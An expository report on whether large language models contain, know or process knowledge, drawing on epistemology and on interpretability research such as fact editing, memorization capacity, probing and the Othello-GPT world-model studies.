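# Do large language models contain knowledge, and can they process theoretical knowledge?

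## What is being asked, and of what kind of system?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on such models. People, including researchers, say that a model knows the capital of France or understands Newtonian mechanics. But as the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) remarks in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, it remains difficult to say what this "knowledge" consists in, or whether there is any.

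The answer depends partly on what we mean by knowing, which philosophers have long disputed. It also depends on which system we mean, because a bare model differs in relevant ways from the chat assistant that a company builds around it.

### Building and using a language model

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, and every connection between units has a number. Each unit multiplies its inputs by these numbers, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. These numbers are most of the model's parameters. They start out random, and training changes them without anyone writing rules of grammar or facts of geography into the network.

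A large language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words that need not make sense on their own. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Its predecessor GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this inconsistency largely explains why such models could struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers.

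The training task is next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", that "Berlin" is a single token, and that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Given "The capital of Germany is", an untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary, so "Berlin" gets about 0.00001. The training procedure scores this prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, which here is about 11.5. A probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.7, and certainty 0. The procedure then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the score, and makes those changes. It repeats this over billions of steps. The largest version of Llama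 2, a model Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

Truth plays no direct part in this procedure. If the document had named Munich as the capital, the same procedure would have adjusted the parameters to make "Munich" more likely. Millière and Buckner write that models that have completed this stage have "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language". If a model does favour true sentences, the reason must be the text it learned from or its later training.

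A working model contains two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. The network uses its parameters to compute new activations for each input, while the parameters stay the same. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current models, each token first becomes a list of numbers, and every layer revises these lists based on the surrounding tokens. A mechanism called attention determines how much each token's list takes from the others. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the numbers for "it" have to draw on those for "class". If a model has a lasting store of facts, that store must therefore be in the parameters, and any interpretation of a particular question must appear in the activations.

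The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure picks one, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution that a model has learned with a single sample from it. This matters for claims about knowledge because the printed answer "Berlin" looks the same whether the model gave that word a probability of 0.99 or 0.4.

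A model trained only to predict the next token continues text plausibly but is not much use for conversation. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then by reinforcement, adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt by how helpful, harmless and honest they find them. The developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then use its scores to adjust the first model's parameters. The score can also come from a program that checks, say, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lin points out that this training changes the same parameters that encode whatever the model learned before, so the result is not a neutral store of information with a separate layer of conversational behaviour on top.

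After that the parameters are frozen, so whatever a model seems to pick up during a conversation comes from the text in its input. Most products add to that text. Developers wrap the model in standing instructions, filters and tools, often including a search engine. When the model outputs a search request as text, the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the results into the input, and the model continues predicting tokens from there. Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory: parametric memory in the model's parameters, contextual memory in the current input, and external memory in databases and documents outside the model. An assistant that correctly reports last night's football score got it from a web page, since training ended long before the match. The same assistant may name the capital of Germany from its parameters alone, in the same confident tone. Lin cites user studies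 which found that people confuse generating an answer with looking one up.

### What it is to know something

Philosophers commonly distinguish knowing a person, knowing that something is the case (propositional knowledge, such as knowing that Berlin is the capital of Germany), and knowing how to do something (practical knowledge, such as knowing how to swim). Gilbert Ryle made the contrast between the last two famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he argued that practical knowledge does not reduce to propositional knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example that shows why many people agree with him. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, truly, that this is a way in which he could swim too. The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. Some philosophers reply that practical knowledge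 is propositional, and that the beginner grasps the proposition in the wrong way, as an onlooker. The dispute continues, but the two terms are useful whichever side is right.

For propositional knowledge the usual starting point is an analysis with three conditions. Someone knows a proposition p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. the person believes p, and
3. the person has a justification for this belief.

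The first condition, truth, explains why nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, even though some people were sure on the day that she had. The second condition, belief, means being close to sure of p, which is more than thinking p fairly likely. The third condition, justification, excludes luck. Someone who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Some look for good grounds within the believer's own mind, while others require only that the belief come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. This analysis of knowledge is called "justified true belief". Philosophers call it traditional, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, its twentieth-century critics were the first to state it in this form.

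In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier (1963) undermined the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He starts from two assumptions that most people would grant. A person can be justified in believing something false, and a person who is justified in believing one claim and correctly deduces a second from it is justified in believing the second too. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he hasn't counted them.

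So Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for it, yet almost nobody wants to say that he knows it. His belief is true because of what is in his own pocket, but his reasons all concern Jones. Justification was supposed to rule out beliefs that are true by luck, but Smith's belief is justified and still true by luck. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs and rival definitions, but none has won wide acceptance. Anyone testing whether a language model has knowledge therefore has to choose a definition first, and also decide what would count as a belief in a machine.

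### Containing, knowing and processing

Much of the research on language models makes no such choice. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) collects phrases from the technical literature, such as knowledge "contained in" models, models that "encode" knowledge, and models with "knowledge gaps". Under one influential test, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But models can pass with one wording and fail with another that means the same, so it is doubtful how much a single pass shows.

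Talk about knowledge in language models can involve at least three different claims: that a model contains knowledge, as a library does; that it knows something, as a person does; and that it processes knowledge, as a calculator processes numbers. These claims are easy to confuse because all three are usually true of an educated adult.

Containing a fact, knowing it and being able to process it are different things, as 17 × 24 = 408 illustrates. A printed table of products contains this fact, but nobody supposes that the table knows it or can multiply. A pocket calculator doesn't store the product but works it out when somebody presses the keys, so it processes without containing, and few people would say it knows anything. A pupil who never learned to multiply but memorized this one answer from a trustworthy teacher does, on most accounts, know that 17 × 24 is 408, but she can't work out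 17 × 25. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes Ryle on a similar contrast, between giving the solutions of multiplication problems by rote and reaching them by calculation. He counted only the second as an exercise of knowing how.

When a language model prints "408", the output fits any of these descriptions. More output can narrow them down a little. There are roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a training text of trillions of tokens can have included only a tiny fraction of them, so consistently correct answers on random pairs would rule out simple memorization. Those answers still wouldn't show which system did the calculation. If the assistant passed the numbers to a calculator program, the model only wrote the request.

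A model also differs from a library in that it has no page on which "408" or "Berlin" stands, and it computes every answer from its parameters. To say that a model contains a fact must therefore mean roughly that its parameters carry the information and that a suitable prompt can bring it out without supplying it. Machine-learning researchers use similar definitions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as the information that a model has stored about its training data, "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered", so remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" counts only as memorization. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the definition is much less demanding than the philosophers' analysis because it requires neither belief nor justification. It doesn't even require truth, since training data contain errors and a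 model can abstract those from their wording just as well.

The most contentious of the three claims is that a model knows things in the way a person does. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. A model might have the information that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without having the information that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The paper considers the dialogue system around the model separately.

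Millière and Buckner accept the description of the training task but dispute what follows from it. They call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a system lacks some capacity because its workings can also be described in humbler terms. One can describe a piano as hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. Getting from "it predicts tokens" to "it knows nothing" takes a further reason to think that a token predictor cannot do what knowing requires. This reply counters only the argument, so it is still possible that models know nothing. To find out, Millière and Buckner want evidence from trained models, gathered through careful experiments on their behaviour and study of their internal mechanisms.

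### Theoretical knowledge, and what depends on the answer

The phrase "theoretical knowledge" is also ambiguous. Writers often use it for propositional knowledge in general. Smith (1988), in *Knowing How vs. Knowing That*, equates it with knowledge that people express in language, above all in propositions. It can also mean knowledge of matters that are not about what to do, such as the square root of 16, or knowledge that comes from books, like that of someone who has read all about running a restaurant but never worked in one. On any of these readings, a model that knew the square root of 16 would have theoretical knowledge, even if it couldn't deal with theories.

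This report uses "theoretical knowledge" in a narrower sense, to mean a grasp of general principles that explain a range of cases and that one can apply to new ones. Someone who can use the principle that force equals mass times acceleration to work out how an unfamiliar arrangement of weights and pulleys will move has at least part of this grasp, which reciting the principle does not require. Theoretical knowledge is also not simply a large stock of propositional knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person might know Newtonian physics, but it is much more doubtful that anyone could know that Newtonian physics is true. Physicists have held since Einstein that it is only approximately right, though engineers still use it with good results.

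Whether a language model is more like a person who knows things or a library matters in practice because it affects how far we can trust what the model tells us. If a friend knows the way to the station, we can normally take her word for it. A library may hold a careful atlas next to a crank's pamphlet, so a reader has to check. Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026) shows what treating a model as a library looks like at scale. They had language models write an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles from their parameters alone, then checked a sample claim by claim, marking each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. The site displays these verdicts on the article pages, but visitors have to check claims outside the sample themselves.

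Checking works for facts that somebody has already written down. A doctor who describes an unusual combination of symptoms to a model, or an engineer with a new design, may find no page to check the answer against, and a store of true sentences would be of limited help to them. They need to be able to rely on the model's processing. The three readings also suggest different remedies for a wrong answer. A search tool may supply a fact that was missing from the parameters, but more search results will not necessarily help if the model had every fact it needed and combined them badly.

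## Are facts stored inside a language model?

### Knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper argued that knowledge can exist without anyone knowing it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he distinguishes knowledge as a state of mind from what he calls objective knowledge, the theories, problems and arguments that people have set down in books. One of his examples is a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. Libraries shelve the volumes, and perhaps nobody ever looks at most of the figures, but Popper counts each one as objective knowledge. The example suits language models well because no person had these figures in mind before the computer printed them.

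Popper argued that an unread book can contain knowledge, against the objection that it holds only ink marks until a reader interprets them. He said that it is a book because somebody could understand it, even if nobody ever does. He compared it to a wasps' nest, which is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left.

On Popper's view, whether something contains knowledge depends on what a reader could get out of it. This test is too easy to pass, because with a suitable codebook a reader can get any fact out of a random string of letters, even though the fact was in the codebook. So anyone who says that a language model contains a fact has to show that the information came from the parameters, and not from the prompt or the researcher's method of reading the model. Popper also counts false theories as objective knowledge, so showing that a model contains knowledge in his sense does not show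 that the knowledge is true.

### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes the list of numbers for each token on its own. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a large set of small memories. Each memory consists of a key, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value, which it adds to the output. Leaving out some details, the layer computes

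FF(x) = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the input, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of memory i, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A memory whose key gives a negative result contributes nothing.

This invented example uses lists of two numbers, while real models use lists of thousands. Suppose that after "The capital of Germany is", the layer's input is x = (1, 2), and that the layer has three memories.

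| Memory | Key | x · key | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (−3, 1) |

The output is 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (2, 2). To choose a word, the model compares the output with a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. Let these be (1, 1) for "Berlin", (2, −1) for "Munich" and (−1, 2) for "Paris". "Berlin" scores highest, with 4, and the other two score 2 each. Yet no single memory in the table gives "Berlin" the highest score. Memory A alone would have produced "Munich", and memory B "Paris". We might describe A as promoting German cities and B as promoting capitals, but neither contains the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

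Real layers often behave like this. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers mostly involved wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often involved a topic, such as television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory. Researchers still use this interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks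 trained to break activations into readable parts.

Attention also plays a role in recall. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-step account of how a model completes "The capital of Ireland is". Feed-forward layers first add information about Ireland to the numbers that represent "Ireland". Information about the relation, "capital of", then travels to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the later layers extracts "Dublin". On this account, asking which component holds the fact is somewhat misleading, because recall depends on how several components connect.

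### Locating and rewriting a fact

A memory's response to a topic doesn't show that the model relies on that memory. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change a model's activations or parameters and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times.

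1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

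Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. By the time the model has processed the last token of "Space Needle", its middle layers seem to have already retrieved information that it will use to output "Seattle".

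Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts in the parameters. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second half of a feed-forward layer as a matrix W that turns a key for a subject into a value carrying information about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute its key k\*, search for a value v\* that makes the model output "Paris", and change W so that it turns k\* into v\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible. Some disturbance is unavoidable. In the simplest case, where the keys already in the layer are spread evenly in all directions, the value for another key q changes by

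(v\* − Wk\*) × (q · k\*) / (k\* · k\*)

Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris also makes it place any subject with a nearly identical key there, but doesn't change the value for a subject whose key is at right angles to the Space Needle's.

In a test on 7,500 false statements, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

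Changing the fact about Curie by editing a layer does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where facts seemed to be stored with where they could be edited, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where the editing methods usually make their changes, but the edits still worked. If tracing showed where to edit, edits to layer 6, for example, should work best on facts that trace to layer 6, but the correlation between tracing to that layer and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was barely more useful when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen a fact.

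Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Similarly, cutting the wire to a radio's loudspeaker silences the radio, although the programme comes from a studio elsewhere. A successful edit shows that changing a particular place in the model can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

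These experiments used short English prompts and models that are small by present standards, and Hase and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for larger ones. Still, I think the experiments show that the parameters carry information specific enough that a targeted change can alter one fact and leave most related facts unchanged. But they leave little reason to expect each fact to be stored in one particular place.

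### How much the parameters can hold

Even without addresses, the parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit through compression. The higher the probability a model gives a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help, so the number of bits saved measures how much information the model has about the text. A model can predict much of an unfamiliar sentence from grammar and general patterns, so savings on ordinary text would not measure memorization alone. The researchers therefore trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704, and a model can save bits only by memorizing the sequences.

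The amount that a model memorized rose with the size of its training set and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, the content of some 36,000 sequences. The overall estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits of computer memory instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

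Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At their rate it could hold

8 × 10⁹ parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

which comes to one bit for every 520 or so tokens of training text. Specifying a date of birth within a known century takes about 15 bits, so this would be enough for 1.9 billion birthdays, if the names cost nothing and the model held nothing else.

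The calculation is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity test had 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than the model with 8 billion. The rate also depends on what a model has to memorize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured with invented facts instead of random tokens. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a test with random labels gave 0.78 bits per parameter. At these rates, the model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of about 2 gigabytes and 0.8 gigabytes, respectively.

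By any of these figures, the model cannot hold a copy of everything it trained on. Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text, and found that once the training set exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less information about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. They then tested whether models could complete passages word for word when given the beginnings. With large training sets with duplicates removed, models completed passages from the training set hardly more often than passages outside it. So a model can complete a passage perfectly without having stored a copy of it.

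### How this differs from a database

Early research nevertheless compared models with databases. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni and colleagues ran the gap-filling test on sentences made from database entries, such as "Dante was born in __". BERT, a Google model from 2018, filled the gap correctly about a third of the time on their largest set of facts. That was impressive for a system that nobody had built to store facts. But as Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) note in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, such recall varied with the language of the prompt as well as its wording, whereas a database returns the same entry for every query that asks for it. (The variation also bears on whether a model has beliefs.)

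We can also search a database in either direction. If it lists Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, we can use it to find her son. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. To test whether this was because the training text mentioned these facts more often in one direction, the researchers trained models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. They could answer such questions when the statement was in the prompt.

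The key-value picture may explain this. If the key represents the subject and the value carries what the model has learned about it, the model cannot use this arrangement to search from the value back to the key. Meng and colleagues found the same asymmetry with ROME. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both took two edits.

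Later work reduced the problem by changing the training. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, which helped them answer reversed questions. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LLaDA, a model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. LLaDA did better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem. The reversal failure therefore comes from training a model to predict text in one direction when the text states a fact in only one order, and is not a limit of neural networks in general.

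A model can also carry information about an answer that it doesn't output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared two ways of ranking right and wrong answers to factual questions. One used the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. The other used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. Across three models, the probe was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by an average of 40% in relative terms. In some cases it ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

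It is less clear how to describe these cases. The researchers supplied the right answer as a candidate, and recognizing an answer generally takes less information than producing it. They had also trained the probe on examples of correct and incorrect answers, so some of the information may come from the probe, as it does from the codebook that turns random letters into facts. But the probe had to judge answers to questions outside its training examples, so it is unlikely to have supplied the particular facts itself. The model seems to contain information that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

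### Telling stored from supplied information

When a model answers correctly with a document in its input, the answer may come from its parameters or from the document. Brink and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to distinguish the two cases. To create examples of each, they took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether the model could supply a name from each one without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name, so that a correct completion had to come from the parameters. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to get it from the passage.

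On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Part of this may reflect the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. When the researchers put an irrelevant passage before questions that the model could answer from its parameters, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from the parameters, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage. It did worse, at 0.72, when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context. Each model also needs its own probe.

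A probe shows only that activations differ, and the difference might play no part in producing the answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the activations. They gave models documents such as "The capital of France is Tokyo" and asked for the capital of France. In other runs, they had measured how activations differ between when the document supports the answer and when it is irrelevant, so that the model has to rely on memory. They then shifted the activations along this difference while the model was answering. Shifting them towards memory switched 71% of answers in one model and 51% in another, typically from "Tokyo" to "Paris", even though the models were instructed to use the document. Shifting them towards the document, when the models were instructed not to use it, switched 85% and 73%. Random shifts of the same size mostly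 had little effect, though in one condition they switched 24%.

One can also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues did this while altering the model's memory of the conversation. In the main experiment, deleting or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. But when they replaced the activations left over from the question and answer with those from a run that had the same words and a different document, the report always matched the one from that other run. So in these experiments the report depended on traces of the earlier computation, not on rereading the document. The researchers leave open whether the traces record that the model used the document or only that a relevant one was available. They tested only one wording of the question about sources, and only runs in which the model's original report was as expected, so the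 result doesn't show that such reports are reliable in general.

### The sense in which a model contains facts

This evidence supports the view that language models contain facts in the modest sense proposed earlier, as information in the parameters that a suitable prompt can bring out. Containing a fact in this sense is a disposition, which a model has even when nothing is prompting it, just as sugar is soluble before it is put in water. The disposition can be patchy. A model may produce a fact in answer to one question but not to its reverse, or carry enough information to distinguish the right answer without ever producing it.

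The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a model contains facts as a database does, with each fact a separate entry that one can find, retrieve from either of the things it relates, and replace. Popper's account of books fits models better than a comparison with actual books would suggest, because on his account, whether something contains knowledge depends on what a reader could get out of it. But a model has to compute a sentence before anyone can interpret it, so much of the reading happens inside the machine. This leaves open whether the states involved in that computation are about Berlin or only about the word "Berlin".

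## Do a model's internal states represent the world?

A state can carry information about something without representing it. A tree adds a ring to its trunk every year, so a forester can learn its age by counting the rings, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of its age. The metal strip in an old thermostat carries information too, because it bends as the room warms up. The thermostat uses this information to switch the heating off when the strip bends far enough. The strip can also be wrong, for example when a lamp left next to it makes it switch off the heating in a cold room.

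In cognitive science, a representation is roughly an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses to stand for it, and that can be inaccurate. Machine-learning researchers often use the word for any activations between a network's input and output, so every language model trivially has representations in that sense. In the stricter cognitive-science sense, a model could carry a great deal of information about Germany without representing anything.

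### What makes a state a representation

Philosophers disagree about what conditions a state must meet to represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet the conditions of each of the main theories.

Informational theories start from the kind of relation that holds between the rings and the tree's age. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if it makes p certain, given suitable background conditions. Others ask only that it make p more likely. A common measure is mutual information,

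I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows Y. Suppose that a square on a game board is black, white or empty with equal probability, which makes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If an activation shows only whether the square is empty, one bit remains in two cases out of three, or 0.67 bits on average. The activation therefore carries about 0.92 bits about the square.

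A language model meets this condition almost too easily. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its linguistic properties as the sentence itself. Processing can preserve or lose information, but can't add any. So if containing information were enough for representation, the written sentence would represent whatever the activations do.

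Causal theories say that a state represents what tends to cause it, so thoughts of zebras represent zebras. A cleverly painted mule can cause such a thought too, but Jerry Fodor argued that it does so only because zebras do, so the thought is still about zebras and is mistaken. Fodor also required that a state influence what the system does in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. To represent cats, a model's activations for "cat" would therefore need a suitable causal connection to cats, and changing them would have to change the output in a way that makes sense.

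According to structural theories, internal states represent a domain when the relations among them mirror relations in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with descriptions of where the 1 was. After seeing examples that covered only north and east, the model could also describe positions to the south and west, so it seems to have learned how the four directions relate. But structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because two pairs of opposites at right angles would fit "rich, poor, old, young" as well as the points of the compass.

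Teleosemantic theories add that what a state represents depends on its function. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies, and occasionally to bees. On a teleosemantic theory it represents flies, because natural selection preserved it for catching flies, and it misfires when it responds to a bee. If it instead represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar kind of selection, since it keeps parameter changes that reduce prediction error. These changes aren't random, as mutations are, but the difference hardly matters, because in both cases a state exists because of what it does. The function of a model's states is harder to identify when the training task is to predict text.

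These theories are easy to combine. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes representations as internal states of a system that have relations to the world the system can exploit, such as correlation or correspondence, and that interact to perform some task. Processes such as natural selection and learning explain why such systems arise.

### Turning the theories into tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from this literature. A pattern of activations represents a property if

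1. the pattern carries information about the property,
2. the system uses that information to perform its task, and
3. the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

One of her invented examples illustrates each criterion. BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher could first train a probe to distinguish nouns from verbs using BERT's activations. They could then alter the information that the probe found and see whether BERT's grammar classifications change accordingly. Finally, they could check the probe's output for "waltzes" in the misclassified sentence. If the output is "verb", and BERT classifies the sentence as grammatical once the researcher has shifted the activations towards "noun", then a misrepresentation probably caused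 the mistake.

Millière and Buckner describe the same kind of test for singular and plural subjects. They add that the test assumes a standard of correctness. An experiment can show that a state leads to bad output, but we need a theory of what the state is supposed to track before we can call the state itself incorrect.

Each step can also mislead. A powerful probe may compute the property from information that the model never uses in that way, so researchers prefer small, simple probes. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property, as happened with some probes for truth that failed on negated sentences. And an intervention may change nothing even though the model uses the representation, because the model has a second route to the same output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a house that is hit by lightning during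 a kitchen fire, where both are burning the house down but preventing only one would not have saved it.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of these methods is to a model that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

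In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as C5, written in a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. Nobody told the model the rules or that there was a board. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

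The list of moves doesn't show the board directly. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 turns black, although D5 isn't in the list or even in the vocabulary. To test whether the model tracked such changes, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the probes weren't working out the board on their own.

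Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for a black disc changes with every move. When the researchers trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

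A linear probe also makes it easy to change the model's activations deliberately, because it gives a direction in activation space for each state of a square. If activations had only two numbers, the direction for "mine" could be (1, 0) and the direction for "yours" (0, 1). The probe would read the activation (3, 1) as "mine", by 3 to 1. Adding 4 × (0, 1) would change it to (3, 5), which the probe would read as "yours". Nanda and colleagues added such directions at every layer and checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board.

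The opening move C5 shows what they were looking for. After it, White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If the researchers change the activations so that D5 reads as white again, and the model really uses this state as its board, then C6 should drop out of its predictions, and B5, D3 and F5 should appear. (No legal game could reach this board, since Black has moved without turning over a disc.)

The researchers compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 test positions. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors before the intervention and 0.10 after it. When the researchers erased a disc instead of changing its colour, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step until the probe gave the desired reading, had worked about as well for changing colours.

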